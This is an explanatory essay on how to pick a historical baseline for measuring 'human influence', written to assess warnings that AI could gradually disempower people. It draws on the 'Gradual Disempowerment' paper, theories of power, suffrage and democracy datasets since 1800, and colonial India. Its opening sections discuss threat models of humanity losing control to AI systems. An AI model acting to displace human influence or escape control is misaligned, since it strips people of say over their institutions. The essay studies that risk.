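# Whose influence does a historical baseline of human control represent?

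## What is a baseline of human influence?

A baseline of human influence is a past level or period used to measure later changes in how much people shape their governments, economies and cultures. Influence here means how much a person's or group's wants or actions change what those systems do. The idea matters in writing about artificial intelligence (AI) because several researchers warn that people could slowly lose influence as machines take over work and decisions, and any such loss is relative to a starting point.

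That starting point is hard to define because "human influence" can mean two things. In 1800 humans ran every government on Earth, wrote all the laws and fought all the wars, but almost none of them could vote, and many lived under colonial rule or in slavery. If influence means that only humans were in charge, it was as high as it could be, but if it means how much say an ordinary person had over the rules they lived under, it was low nearly everywhere. Both descriptions are accurate, so a warning that humans are about to lose influence means different things depending on which one it starts from.

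### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the version of the warning that later papers keep citing. It describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in all three. This process involves no takeover or plot, whereas much writing on AI catastrophe imagines a sudden event in which a powerful system escapes control or a person misuses one.

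According to the paper, markets and governments are currently "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly reward and produce outcomes people want. Two kinds of influence keep them that way. People exercise explicit influence on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company, buy products that fit their values, or prefer to work in one industry over another. They also have implicit influence, which requires no intention, because the system cannot run without them. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has a practical reason to school them, keep them reasonably content, and sometimes give them rights. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what firms sell. (By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century.) Culture depends on people too, since beliefs and customs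 spread through human minds, and a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear with it.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more than explicit influence, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it. Their closest real case is the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. It taxes its people less, needs their cooperation less, and can use the money to keep the loyalty of social elites and the army. AI could put many governments in a similar position. If machines produce most of the output, and so most of the tax revenue, and also do the paperwork and staff the security forces, a ruler has much less reason to care what the population thinks. Explicit influence also weakens, because a strike has little force against an employer who can run the plant without the strikers, and consumers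 without wages have little spending to withhold.

The three systems also affect one another, so the obvious remedies are less safe than they appear. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People are fed, but their income now comes from a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. All of this depends on what AI can do and how widely firms and governments adopt it. The premise about implicit influence also still needs testing against periods when rulers depended on people and treated them badly anyway.

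### What "fairly aligned" leaves open

In the first footnote of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". They claim only that some mechanisms currently tie existing systems to people and that AI threatens those mechanisms. They do not claim that these systems satisfy people completely or in every instance, and they decline to argue whether the systems are ethical or just.

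The footnote sets justice aside, which is a fair way to limit a paper. But "individually or collectively" doesn't specify whose wants count or how to weigh them. A plantation colony, for example, gave its planters much of what they wanted and its enslaved workers almost nothing. Even with justice set aside, we can't say how aligned the colony was without first making those choices.

The original abstract refers to implicit alignment with "human interests". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) changed this to "human preferences" in *Position*, the version they published at a machine-learning conference later in 2025. The change adds a further difficulty. Interests are what is good for people, and preferences are what they want. A historian can make a decent guess at the interests of an illiterate farm worker in 1800 (food, safety, land), but the preferences of people who left no records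 are much harder to recover.

### The metrics, applied to 1800

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements for each of the three systems. The table lists the main ones. Its last column applies them to 1800, which their paper does not do.

| System | Proposed metric | Reading for 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Varies by country |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, as a category apart from labour and capital | Zero |
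| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Zero |
| Economy | Scale of unsupervised AI spending | Zero |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | All in human-centred industries |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that humans mainly create | All of it |
| Culture | Prevalence and depth of personal relationships between humans and AI | None |
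| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can follow it | Varies by country |
| Politics | Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | None |
| Politics | Effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes | Very low, where such mechanisms existed at all |

They add tests of how well AI models can sway people's emotions, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, and want similar metrics for narrower systems such as research and education.

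Most of these metrics track how far AI has displaced people, so every year before computers, including 1800, gets a perfect score on them. That is fine for detecting displacement, but it means most of the list can't distinguish an absolute monarchy from a democracy. Labour's share of GDP does vary across the past, but it doesn't show whether workers decide anything, only what they receive. Only the last row directly concerns how much say ordinary people had, but it is the vaguest entry and comes with no suggested measure.

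Kulveit and colleagues write that detecting disempowerment is hard partly because, for many of these systems, "we lack external reference points" for the degree of alignment. For example, there is no perfectly aligned economy to compare with the real one. In practice, this pushes researchers towards history, because the only comparison always available is between a system and its own past. Whatever was unequal about that past then becomes part of the baseline.

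The same gap appears in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which asks for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It suggests that with a clearer concept, methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might detect gradual disempowerment early. But a time series needs a first observation, and choosing that observation means choosing a baseline.

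### Who "humans" are in the argument

When Kulveit and colleagues state their conclusion, they use "humans" to mean everyone together, warning of the disempowerment of "humanity at large". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also defines the outcome collectively, as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it.

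The mechanisms, however, concern particular people. In the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*, workers, unions and consumers lose leverage. In the part on the state, citizens, voters and taxpayers lose it, and Kulveit and colleagues contrast the population of an autocracy with its "ruling elite". They also expect "average humans" to contribute less in tax, so a government would lose less by rolling back their rights. They argue that a government cannot do too much harm to the portion of the population from which it draws its police and soldiers. If that is right, an army drawn from one region or ethnic group gives implicit influence to that group and rather little to anybody else.

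The argument thus moves from losses by particular groups to a loss by humanity. This step works if AI displaces everyone, including owners and rulers, but not if influence merely moves from workers to the people who own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in "a small group of humans", and reply that one must also consider power passing to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. An ordinary worker could lose equally in both cases, but humanity as a whole loses influence only when power passes to AI systems.

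To show what relative disempowerment in culture might look like, they point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists in some ways produce and circulate more work than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. These peoples lost influence to other humans, so a count for all of humanity would show no loss.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They insist that any statement about control must specify who holds it and at what level, because one group may control a situation in which another has lost control. They use three scales: individuals, coordinated groups (from a small firm up to the international system) and humanity. Research at one scale does not automatically apply to another. For instance, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines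 "situational disempowerment" among individual users of language models. Its link to the larger scenario depends on a further assumption, that teams of humans and AI whose output drifts from human values could outcompete purely human labour.

### Baseline, indicator, aggregate, median, elite

To distinguish the terms, suppose an island has 101 adults and 100 public decisions to make each year. Five landowners settle 80 of these in private, and all 101 adults vote on the other 20.

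A researcher picks this year as the baseline. Her indicator, the measured quantity she uses as a sign of influence, is the number of decisions in which a person has a vote. The landowners are the elite, the small group with the most influence, and each scores 100. The median person is the one in the middle when she ranks everyone by influence, breaking ties at random, and scores 20. Aggregate human influence is the combined influence of all the islanders, regardless of who holds it. It is 100 because people make every decision.

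Then the islanders install an automated system. If it takes over the 20 open votes, the aggregate and each landowner drop to 80, and the median person drops to zero. If it instead takes over 40 of the landowners' decisions, the aggregate and each landowner drop to 60, and the median person stays at 20. The aggregate falls twice as far in the second case, even though nearly everyone on the island keeps the influence they had.

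The researcher's count is crude. A vote among five people is worth more than a vote among 101, and the landowners may hold back in their private meetings for fear of a revolt. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff treats such imprecision as normal in the field. He describes power as an underlying trait that researchers infer from signs, each of which has only a probable connection with it. His four signs are who benefits from what a society values, who governs, who wins disputes, and who has a reputation for power. He advises using several at once so that their separate errors cancel out. These signs all compare groups within a society, so they are useful for locating an elite but of little help in estimating a total for humanity.

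A baseline can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this as a shifting baseline. Each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks it first encountered as normal, ignores what earlier generations saw, and so underestimates the whole decline. People who grew up with universal suffrage can make the opposite error about political influence if they take suffrage as normal and assume that people in earlier centuries had it too.

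### Power to and power over

Some of the trouble with 1800 comes from an ambiguity in the idea of power itself. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined power as a relation between people. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. (He was content to use "influence" and "control" as interchangeable with "power" for this purpose.) He then gave it a number:

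M = P(B responds, if A acts) − P(B responds, if A does not act)

His example is a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. The professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, and the chance rises to 99%. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is therefore 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, the request has given the professor no power.

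The subtraction is the hard part of building a baseline. To say how much influence farm workers had over a parliament in 1800, a historian must know both what the parliament did and what it would have done had the workers acted differently. Dahl also separates the base of power, meaning the resources a person can draw on, from the responses the person actually obtains, and he holds that only the responses give a true comparison. Labour's share of GDP is a measure of resources, so it supports a conclusion about workers' influence only if we also assume that those resources produce responses.

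Dahl also saw no valid way to combine the range of behaviour affected, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale of power. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to attend a Friday examination, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but he had no valid way to say which of them had more power. He thought people could be ranked within a single domain, and proposed ranking United States senators by their power over foreign policy or over taxation. By the same reasoning, "the median person" has a fairly clear meaning for national legislation but a doubtful one for government, economy and culture combined.

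A rival tradition defines power as an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts that Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as present means to obtain some future good, and that Peter Morriss treats power as a capacity, which someone may have without ever using it. This is power to bring something about, as opposed to power over other people. Some philosophers regard power over others as one kind of ability, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg regard "power to" and "power over" as different concepts.

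The sociologist Talcott Parsons drew a related distinction for groups in 1960, which the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* summarises. Distributive power is "power by A over B", and if the total is fixed, one side can gain only what the other loses. Collective power is "the power of A and B together", and cooperation can increase it for both. Domhoff says that there would be nothing worth fighting over without collective power, which he attributes to a group's organisation, cooperation, morale and technology.

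A society can therefore gain much collective power while its members stay as unequal as before. An industrial state of 1900 could lay railways and run factories on a scale that no state of 1800 could match, but this growth in capacity does not show which of its inhabitants chose where the railways went. Fears about AI also concern both collective capacity and power over others. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by the philosopher Adam Bales that distinguishes domination, where AI systems exercise power over humans, from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where they play the key part in deciding humanity's future.

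The philosopher Iris Marion Young would object to much of this scoring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she rejects the idea that power is "a kind of stuff" that individuals hold in larger or smaller amounts. For her, power is a relation that exists only in action, and a static table of shares leaves out the institutions that keep people in their places. She has a point about the island, where the landowners' 80 decisions depend on a property system that a count of votes doesn't record. Her objection is a reason not to treat the scores as quantities that people own and could distribute. But we can still compare what different people can get a government to do, and that comparison is enough for a ranking.

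### Whose influence?

A researcher could choose among three baselines. One is the influence of the median person, who in 1800 was probably a peasant in Asia with no vote and some leverage as a source of labour and tax. That person had little influence, so it could rise a great deal, and a later loss would show up as soon as ordinary people became less necessary or their votes counted for less.

An indicator could instead track an elite of rulers, large owners and organised interests. Their influence in 1800 was high, and historians can often trace it because these groups left records. It might also be among the last to fall, since owners and rulers could gain from AI for years while everyone else lost influence.

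The remaining candidate is humanity as a whole. Its influence has grown enormously since 1800 if measured as the capacity to get things done, but its share of all influence was already 100% then, because no machine held any. The abolition of slavery and the spread of the vote did not change that share.

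## How many people could vote, and since when?

The vote is only one part of a person's influence, but it is the easiest part to date, because a law usually determines who can vote. Researchers have gone through those laws country by country, back to 1789, but they don't all count the same thing. In Switzerland in 1950, for example, men could vote and women could not. By the researchers' rules, that gives Switzerland 50% on one measure, one point out of two on another, and a place in the top class on a third.

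### How researchers count voters

The most direct measure comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, which estimates the share of adult citizens with the legal right to vote in national elections. *Share of population with suffrage* (2026), a page on the statistics website Our World in Data, sets out the coding rules. Universal suffrage scores 100%, universal male suffrage scores 50%, and the years before a country has any electoral rules score zero. Where the law required property, tax payments, literacy or membership of a particular race, the coders estimate how many adults qualified, using sources such as literacy rates and the distribution of wealth. A figure for 1850 may therefore rest partly on a guess about how many men owned enough land. If the information is very poor, the coders also draw on conditions in similar countries.

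This measure covers only the law. If a ruler cancels elections but leaves the electoral law alone, the score does not change. The score also does not depend on whether voters have a choice. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave the vote to practically all adults, but their ballots listed a single candidate.

The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy is simpler. The political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning codes each country by its situation on 31 December, and Our World in Data's *Universal right to vote* (2026) combines two of his indicators into one scale. A country gets 2 if virtually all men and women who are citizens may vote, 1 if only men may, and 0 otherwise. The scale is more dependable for the nineteenth century because it doesn't require an estimate of how many men met a property test. However, a country where half the men can vote gets 0, the same as an absolute monarchy. Our World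 in Data's stricter version, *Universal right to vote in practice* (2026), also requires a country to hold elections for both its legislature and its chief executive. Despite its title, it still ignores informal obstacles to voting.

Regimes of the World, the classification behind most statements about how many people live in democracies, measures something broader than suffrage. Its creators, Anna Lührmann, Marcus Tannenberg and Staffan Lindberg, sort countries into four classes:

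| Class | What citizens have |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multi-party elections for the chief executive, or none for the legislature |
| Electoral autocracy | Multi-party elections for both, without the freedoms that would make them fair |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multi-party elections |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive |

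The evidence is mostly expert judgment. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, V-Dem uses on average 38 experts per country and five per topic, with fewer for the years before 1900, and reconciles their answers with a statistical model. A democracy must also score above 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and follows Robert Dahl's list of democratic institutions. A country's classification can depend more on this cut-off than on events. In one edition of the data, Zambia was classified as an electoral autocracy from 1994 to 2004, with a score of 0.49, and as a democracy in 2005, when its score rose slightly above 0.5.

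A country can qualify for one of these classes when political rights are broad, even if they are not universal. When researchers turn the classes into numbers of people, they count a country's whole population in its class, including children and anyone the law kept from voting.

### Britain from 1832 to 1928

Britain extended the vote in steps, so it shows how the measures differ when applied to the same history. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of adult men who could vote after each reform. The table's last two columns apply the V-Dem and Lexical Index rules to those figures, assuming men were half of all adults. They are not the datasets' own entries.

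| Reform | Adult men with the vote | Implied share of all adults | Implied Lexical Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | 11.8% | About 6% | 0 |
| 1832 | 17.4% | About 9% | 0 |
| 1867 | 33% | About 17% | 0 |
| 1884 | About 55% | About 28% | 0 |
| 1918 | All | More than half | 1 |
| 1928 | All | All | 2 |

Most British men had the vote from 1884, and most British adults from 1918. The 1918 reform gave the vote to all men and to most women over 30, and women under 30 gained it in 1928. Britain's score on the Lexical Index does not change until 1918, although the share of men who could vote had already grown from about one in nine to more than half.

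Even the percentages overstate how widely voting power was shared in early elections, because they count every voter equally. Basu and colleagues mention that Parliament also had to abolish rotten boroughs (seats with so few voters that a patron could control them), stop the sale of votes and make the ballot secret. Before the secret ballot, a landlord could find out how his tenant had voted. Some men also had more than one vote. In *Women & the Vote*, the political scientist Teele (2020) explains that under early British and Swedish rules a householder with a second home could vote there too.

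Britain was not unusually restrictive for its time. *Global Struggle for Suffrage Expansion* puts the Dutch electorate in the mid-nineteenth century at about 2.5% of the whole population, including children. If adult men were about a quarter of the population, roughly one in ten of them could vote, close to the British level before 1832. Belgium required voters to pay a minimum tax until 1893, when a reform gave the vote to all men over 25 and, by some estimates, multiplied the number of voters more than tenfold.

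### Switzerland and the other half of the adults

In 1848 Switzerland became the first country to give men a lasting general right to vote. The Regimes of the World data have classified it as a liberal democracy, the highest category, since 1849. Women could not vote or stand in national elections until 1971, so Switzerland was in that category for 122 years while half its adults had no say in choosing the government.

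The coding is correct, because the threshold applies to a combined index in which fair elections and a free press can make up for a suffrage score of 50%. But anyone who uses the class to count people with political rights will wrongly include every Swiss woman of 1900 or 1950. V-Dem's suffrage share and the Lexical Index both reflect the change of 1971, but Switzerland's class stays the same.

Switzerland was late to give women the vote, but many other countries also gave it to some men first. By Teele's count, about 44% of countries did so, while about 15% gave the vote to everyone at once. In 28%, a colonial power or an occupier imposed women's suffrage, and 14% followed a mixed path, often with a new constitution after a dictatorship. Women also sometimes lost the vote, as in New Jersey and what is now Québec, where lawmakers rewrote the rules to exclude them.

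In 1880 virtually no women anywhere could vote in a national election, so at most about half of the world's adults could. The actual share was lower, because most men could not vote either. In 1900 all men could vote in about 18% of countries and women in fewer than 1%, according to research by Ramirez and colleagues cited by UALR Exhibits, a history site of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. Those are shares of countries, so they don't convert into shares of people. By 1930 more than thirty countries had given women the vote on the same terms as men, according to Teele, and every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has given it to women too.

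### Law and practice in the United States

Women's right to vote "on the same terms as men", which Teele calls equal suffrage, is a lower standard than "universal suffrage", a term Teele reserves for countries where all adult men and women can vote. The United States had equal suffrage from 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote. At least 20 nations had done this earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Key facts about women’s suffrage around the world* (2020). Some groups of American women still faced barriers to voting for decades after 1920.

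Most of those barriers were racial. Since 1870, the Constitution had forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race, so Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests instead. Local registrars decided who passed the tests, and violence deterred many Black citizens from trying to vote. This system kept most Black Southerners from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

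V-Dem's suffrage measure can capture only part of this. A literacy requirement is a legal condition, so the coders can lower the score by the number of adults who couldn't read. But the measure excludes restrictions that exist only in practice, so it misses the abuse when a registrar failed a Black schoolteacher and passed an illiterate white farmer. The Lexical Index also excludes informal restrictions, even in its "in practice" version, because the United States did hold its elections. The experts behind Regimes of the World can consider such abuse when they judge whether elections are fair, but they give the whole country one label, which covers both a white voter in Boston and a Black sharecropper in Mississippi.

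Other governments wrote the exclusion into law. According to Verdict, a business news site, First Nations people in Canada gained the vote in 1960 and Aboriginal Australians in 1962. In South Africa, white women gained it in 1930 and Black women in 1994. These cases are easier to code because race appears in the law. An exclusion written into law therefore lowers a country's suffrage score, but the score may not change when officials exclude people at registration instead.

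### The world since 1800

Our World in Data's *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (2021) combines the regime classes with population figures. The classification starts in 1900, and the site extends it back to 1789 using V-Dem's historical data. For colonies, it often has to use the class of a larger territory, so Bangladesh before 1947 is given colonial India's class.

No country was a democracy in 1800. Britain and the United States were electoral autocracies with 22 million inhabitants between them, about 2% of humanity, and everyone else lived in a closed autocracy. Most of the 22 million could not vote either, since they included women, children, enslaved Americans and nearly nine in ten British men.

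In 1900, three in four people still lived in closed autocracies, and most of the rest lived in electoral autocracies. Australia, Belgium and Switzerland were liberal democracies with a combined 14 million inhabitants, and France and New Zealand were electoral democracies with a combined 41 million. Of these five countries, only New Zealand let women vote nationally, starting in 1893. Excluding children and the women of the other four countries, perhaps a third of the 55 million people could vote. The list of democracies omits Britain, where more than half of men could vote, and the United States.

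Large numbers of people have lived in democracies only since the Second World War. In 1950, almost 200 million people lived in liberal democracies and another 230 million in electoral democracies. India's transition in the 1950s then added almost 400 million people, nearly doubling the total.

The next table combines the series. Its figures for 2005 and 2025 come from V-Dem's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Our World in Data. The shares for 1900, 1950 and 2016 are rough estimates, calculated by dividing by world populations of about 1.6, 2.5 and 7.5 billion.

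| Year | People in democracies | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | None | 0% |
| 1900 | 55 million | About 3% |
| 1950 | About 430 million | About 17% |
| Late 1990s | About 3 billion | More than half |
| 2005 | About half of humanity | 50% |
| 2016 | About 3.8 billion | Just over half |
| 2025 | 2.2 billion | 26% |

In 2025, 26% of the world's people lived in democracies, 7% in liberal democracies and 19% in electoral ones. Another 46% lived in electoral autocracies and 28% in closed autocracies, so more people lived in closed autocracies than in all democracies combined. The split was much closer by number of countries, with 87 democracies and 92 autocracies.

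### When did the median person live in a democracy?

The median person lives in a democracy only if more than half of humanity does. On the current figures from Our World in Data, the share passed half by the late 1990s and fell back below it in 2017. It has therefore been above half for only about two decades since 1789, and never far above. In an older edition of the series, reported by the Greek news site Proto Thema, the share peaked at 54% in 2000. V-Dem's figure for 2005 is 50%.

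Even 54% overstates how many people could vote in a fair election, because it includes children. Roughly a third of humanity was under 18 in 2000, so adults living in democracies were never close to half of all humans. It seems fairer to leave children out of the ranking, as V-Dem's suffrage measure does, but a researcher has to make that choice explicitly.

The median adult probably gained the legal right to vote earlier, around the middle of the twentieth century, when India adopted universal suffrage, women gained the vote across most of Latin America, and many African colonies moved towards independence. For several decades after that, the median adult could legally vote but lived under a government that had not been chosen in free elections. A baseline of 1975 would therefore look quite good when measured by the legal right to vote, but poor when measured by whether people lived under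 freely elected governments.

The dates for the democratic majority also change between editions. Each year V-Dem adds experts and recalculates its scores for every past year, as Nord and colleagues explain, so a new edition can change the figures for 2005. The sources also use different population data. V-Dem takes its figures from the World Bank, while Our World in Data combines Gapminder, the United Nations and a historical database called HYDE. Because the share stayed within a few points of 50% for twenty years, small revisions are enough to change the year in which it crosses 50%.

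Our World in Data also changes some of V-Dem's coding rules. It treats leaders who seized power by force as unelected even if their country had held elections before, such as Fulgencio Batista after his 1952 coup in Cuba. It also classes a country as a closed autocracy in any year when regular legislative elections were not on course, while V-Dem sometimes classes it as an electoral autocracy. This second rule moves people between the two kinds of autocracy, so it affects the figure of three in four for 1900 more than the date of the democratic majority.

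India matters far more than any of this. In the current data, it became an electoral autocracy in 2017, which moved well over a billion people out of the democratic total in a single year. The edition that Proto Thema reported dates the drop to 2019, when the share of people living in democracies fell from 50% to 32%, mainly because of India. V-Dem's experts saw declines in the independence of the body that runs elections, in the fairness of elections, and above all in freedom of expression, the media and civil society. Indian adults kept their legal right to vote throughout, so the suffrage share has no corresponding fall.

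Researchers disagree about whether India belongs on the autocratic side. Our World in Data points out that other datasets also find India has become less democratic, but still class it as a democracy overall. V-Dem has a "grey zone" for countries whose scores are too close to the threshold to classify with confidence, but Nord and colleagues do not place India in it. Their uncertainty about borderline countries means the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

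Unless India counts as a democracy, democracies have never held more than half of the world's population. Their share peaked at 54% in 2000, but without India, which has roughly a sixth of the world's people, it would have been well under half. In 2016, 3.8 billion people lived in democracies. Without India, the number would have been about 2.5 billion, or a third of humanity.

Reclassifying India as a democracy in 2025 would add about 1.4 billion people and raise the share of the world's people living in democracies from V-Dem's headline figure of 26% to roughly 44%, still short of a majority. To get to about half, a researcher would also have to count the borderline autocracies, chiefly Indonesia and Mexico, as democracies, while still counting borderline democracies such as Nigeria and Kenya.

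## Who decided for people under colonial rule?

India mattered as much to the distribution of influence in 1913 as it does now, and its more than 300 million people then had a government that answered to London. For much of the first half of the twentieth century, between a quarter and a third of humanity lived in colonies. Their position differed from that of voteless people elsewhere. A British labourer without a vote in 1850 lived under a Parliament that some of his neighbours elected, whereas nobody in India elected its government.

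### How many people lived in colonies?

The rows of this table rest on different counts, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Date | People in colonies | Share of humanity | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 95 million | About 8% | European colonies |
| 1913 | About 550 million | 31% | Possessions of the Western empires |
| 1938–39 | At least 590 million | At least a quarter | British, French and Dutch possessions only |
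| 1945 | 750 million | Almost a third | Territories dependent on colonial powers |
| End of 1960 | More than 80 million | About 3% | Territories that became independent later |
| Today | Fewer than 2 million | Far below 0.1% | The 17 territories on the United Nations list |

The 1830 figure comes from notes on a course by the historian Bouda Etemad, which Baripedia's *Great Britain* reproduces. Britain ruled 92% of the 95 million, most of them in India. The whole subcontinent had far more inhabitants than that, so the count probably leaves out many Indian states whose princes had accepted British supremacy by treaty.

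The United Nations estimates that 750 million people lived under colonial rule in 1945. That total must include India, which was a founding member of the organisation although a British viceroy still governed it. By the time the General Assembly called for an end to colonial rule in December 1960, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and most of French Africa were already independent. *Decolonization remains high on agenda of international community* (1988) counts some 60 territories, with more than 80 million inhabitants, that became independent later. France never put Algeria on the UN list of non-self-governing territories, because French law treated it as part of France, so a count based on that list misses roughly ten million people.

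Counting countries instead of people gives a very different history of colonial rule. Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies* (2023) counts how many of today's countries eight European powers ruled in each year, using a dataset that Bastian Becker compiled from four earlier ones. Voronoi's *Charting the Historical Prevalence of European Overseas Colonies* reprints the totals: 45 in 1800, 32 in 1850, 84 in 1900, 82 in 1950 and none in 2000. The count fell in the early nineteenth century as Spain lost most of Latin America, even though Britain was conquering India, which had many times more people than Latin America, in the same decades. The 1950 total is also almost the same as the 1900 total, although more than 500 million people in India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Burma and Ceylon had just become independent.

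The dataset covers only overseas colonies of those eight powers, so it omits Korea under Japan and Central Asia under Russia. It also assigns exact dates to changes that were often gradual. British troops occupied Egypt in 1882, but Britain did not declare it a protectorate until 1914. (A protectorate kept its own ruler while a foreign power controlled its defence and diplomacy, and often much else.) Where the earlier datasets disagree, Our World in Data uses the latest date, which would be 1914 for Egypt if any of them used the formal declaration. Our World in Data's *Population colonized by region* (2023) applies the same dates to population figures, so a legal formality can add millions of people to the colonised total or remove them from it.

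Many tables list Canadians and Australians as colonial subjects, although they elected their own governments long before 1913. Etemad's course distinguishes colonies of settlement, such as Canada, Australia and New Zealand, from colonies of exploitation, such as India, and from mixed colonies such as South Africa, where a white minority ruled a Black majority. In figures for 1916 on the Marxists Internet Archive, Britain's colonies have 394 million inhabitants, about 24% of the world's population, of whom only 17 million live in the American and Australian colonies. Leaving those colonies out would lower the total by about 4%, so how settlers are counted matters much less here than how India is counted.

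### Who could vote in British India?

Shareholders of the East India Company were the first people with a vote on the government of British India. According to Baripedia's *The major stages of European expansion from the 16th to the 20th centuries*, the Company, a private firm with its own army, won control of Bengal in 1757, and British rule reached almost the whole subcontinent by the 1850s. The shareholders elected the Company's directors, and from 1773 they needed £1,000 of stock to vote. Parliament supervised the Company more and more closely, and the Crown replaced it in 1858.

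Indians got direct elections to provincial councils only with the Government of India Act of 1919. Cassan, Iyer and Mirza (2022) study Indian elections from 1921 to 1957 in *Enfranchisement, Political Participation and Political Competition*. The table combines their figures with the powers of the elected members.

| Election | Who could vote | Share of the whole population | What elected politicians controlled |
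|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Men above a level of income or property | 2.5% | Some provincial matters, such as education and health |
| 1937 | Men and some women, with much lower property thresholds | 11.7% | Most provincial government |
| 1951–52 | All citizens aged 21 or over | 49.1% | Provincial and national government |

Under the 1919 Act, the provincial governors kept control of land revenue, finance, and law and order. An elected minister who wanted more schools therefore depended on the governor's side of the government to pay for them. Above the provinces, the viceroy in Delhi answered to the Secretary of State for India, a member of the British cabinet, and the two kept control of defence and foreign policy. Most members of the central assembly were elected, but they could not dismiss the viceroy's government, and he could enact laws they had rejected.

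The electorate was also divided by religion. Muslims voted in separate constituencies for Muslim candidates, an arrangement Britain introduced in 1909. Winning candidates tended to be landlords, merchants and lawyers who relied on personal followings, partly because the Indian National Congress, the only party with a national presence, boycotted several of the elections.

The Act of 1935 greatly lowered the thresholds for voting. In Bengal, for instance, a man could now qualify by living in a house worth 42 rupees instead of 150. Some provinces also gave the vote to educated people or literate women, and the wives and widows of better-off male voters gained it too. Governors now had to follow their ministers' advice except in cases such as a "grave menace to peace or tranquillity". After the 1937 elections, Congress formed governments in eight of the eleven provinces.

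These governments lasted about two years. In 1939 the viceroy announced, without consulting any Indian representatives, that India had entered the Second World War, and all the Congress ministries resigned in protest. Elected politicians had run the schools in Bombay and Bihar but had no say over whether India went to war.

The percentages in the table are shares of the whole population, including children. If about half of all Indians were adults, roughly 5% of adults could vote in 1921 and just under a quarter in 1937. The figures for Britain were about 6% before 1832 and 28% after 1884, so on suffrage alone, India in 1937 resembled Britain in the later nineteenth century. But the comparison overstates Indian voters' influence, because British voters elected the Parliament that controlled the army and the budget, while most Indian voters elected only provincial legislatures.

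In 1951–52, the electorate grew to about half the population, and the government it chose could set taxes, command the army and change the constitution. The new constitution ended separate electorates but reserved seats for the Scheduled Castes, at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy, and for the Scheduled Tribes. The share of Indians who could vote rose about twentyfold between 1921 and 1951, but this understates the change because each election could also decide much more.

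### Did the new voters vote?

Cassan and colleagues wanted to know what a wider franchise does to politics in a poor country. They collected results from the eight main provinces of British India, grouped constituencies into districts with stable borders, and compared districts where the electorate grew a lot with districts where it grew less. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in outcome = a + g × (change in share of people who could vote) + controls + error

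The controls include literacy, religion, urbanisation and population growth. The constant *a* absorbs anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a national campaign. The comparison for the 1935 reform is between 1926 and 1937, because Congress boycotted the 1930 election. For universal suffrage, it is between 1945 and 1951.

When the outcome is the share of the population that voted, *g* would equal 1 if every newly eligible person voted and the old voters behaved as before. It was 0.41 after the first reform and 0.30 after the second, so a district where the electorate grew by an extra ten percentage points gained about four extra points of people voting after the first reform and three after the second. About half of registered voters voted before each reform (51% in 1926 and 49% in 1945), so adding people who voted at a rate of about 30% or 40% lowered turnout.

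This is consistent with the rise in national turnout from 51% in 1926 to 57% in 1937, when Congress contested the elections across India for the first time. The constant in the equation captures that general rise. Turnout still did worse in the districts that had gained the most new voters.

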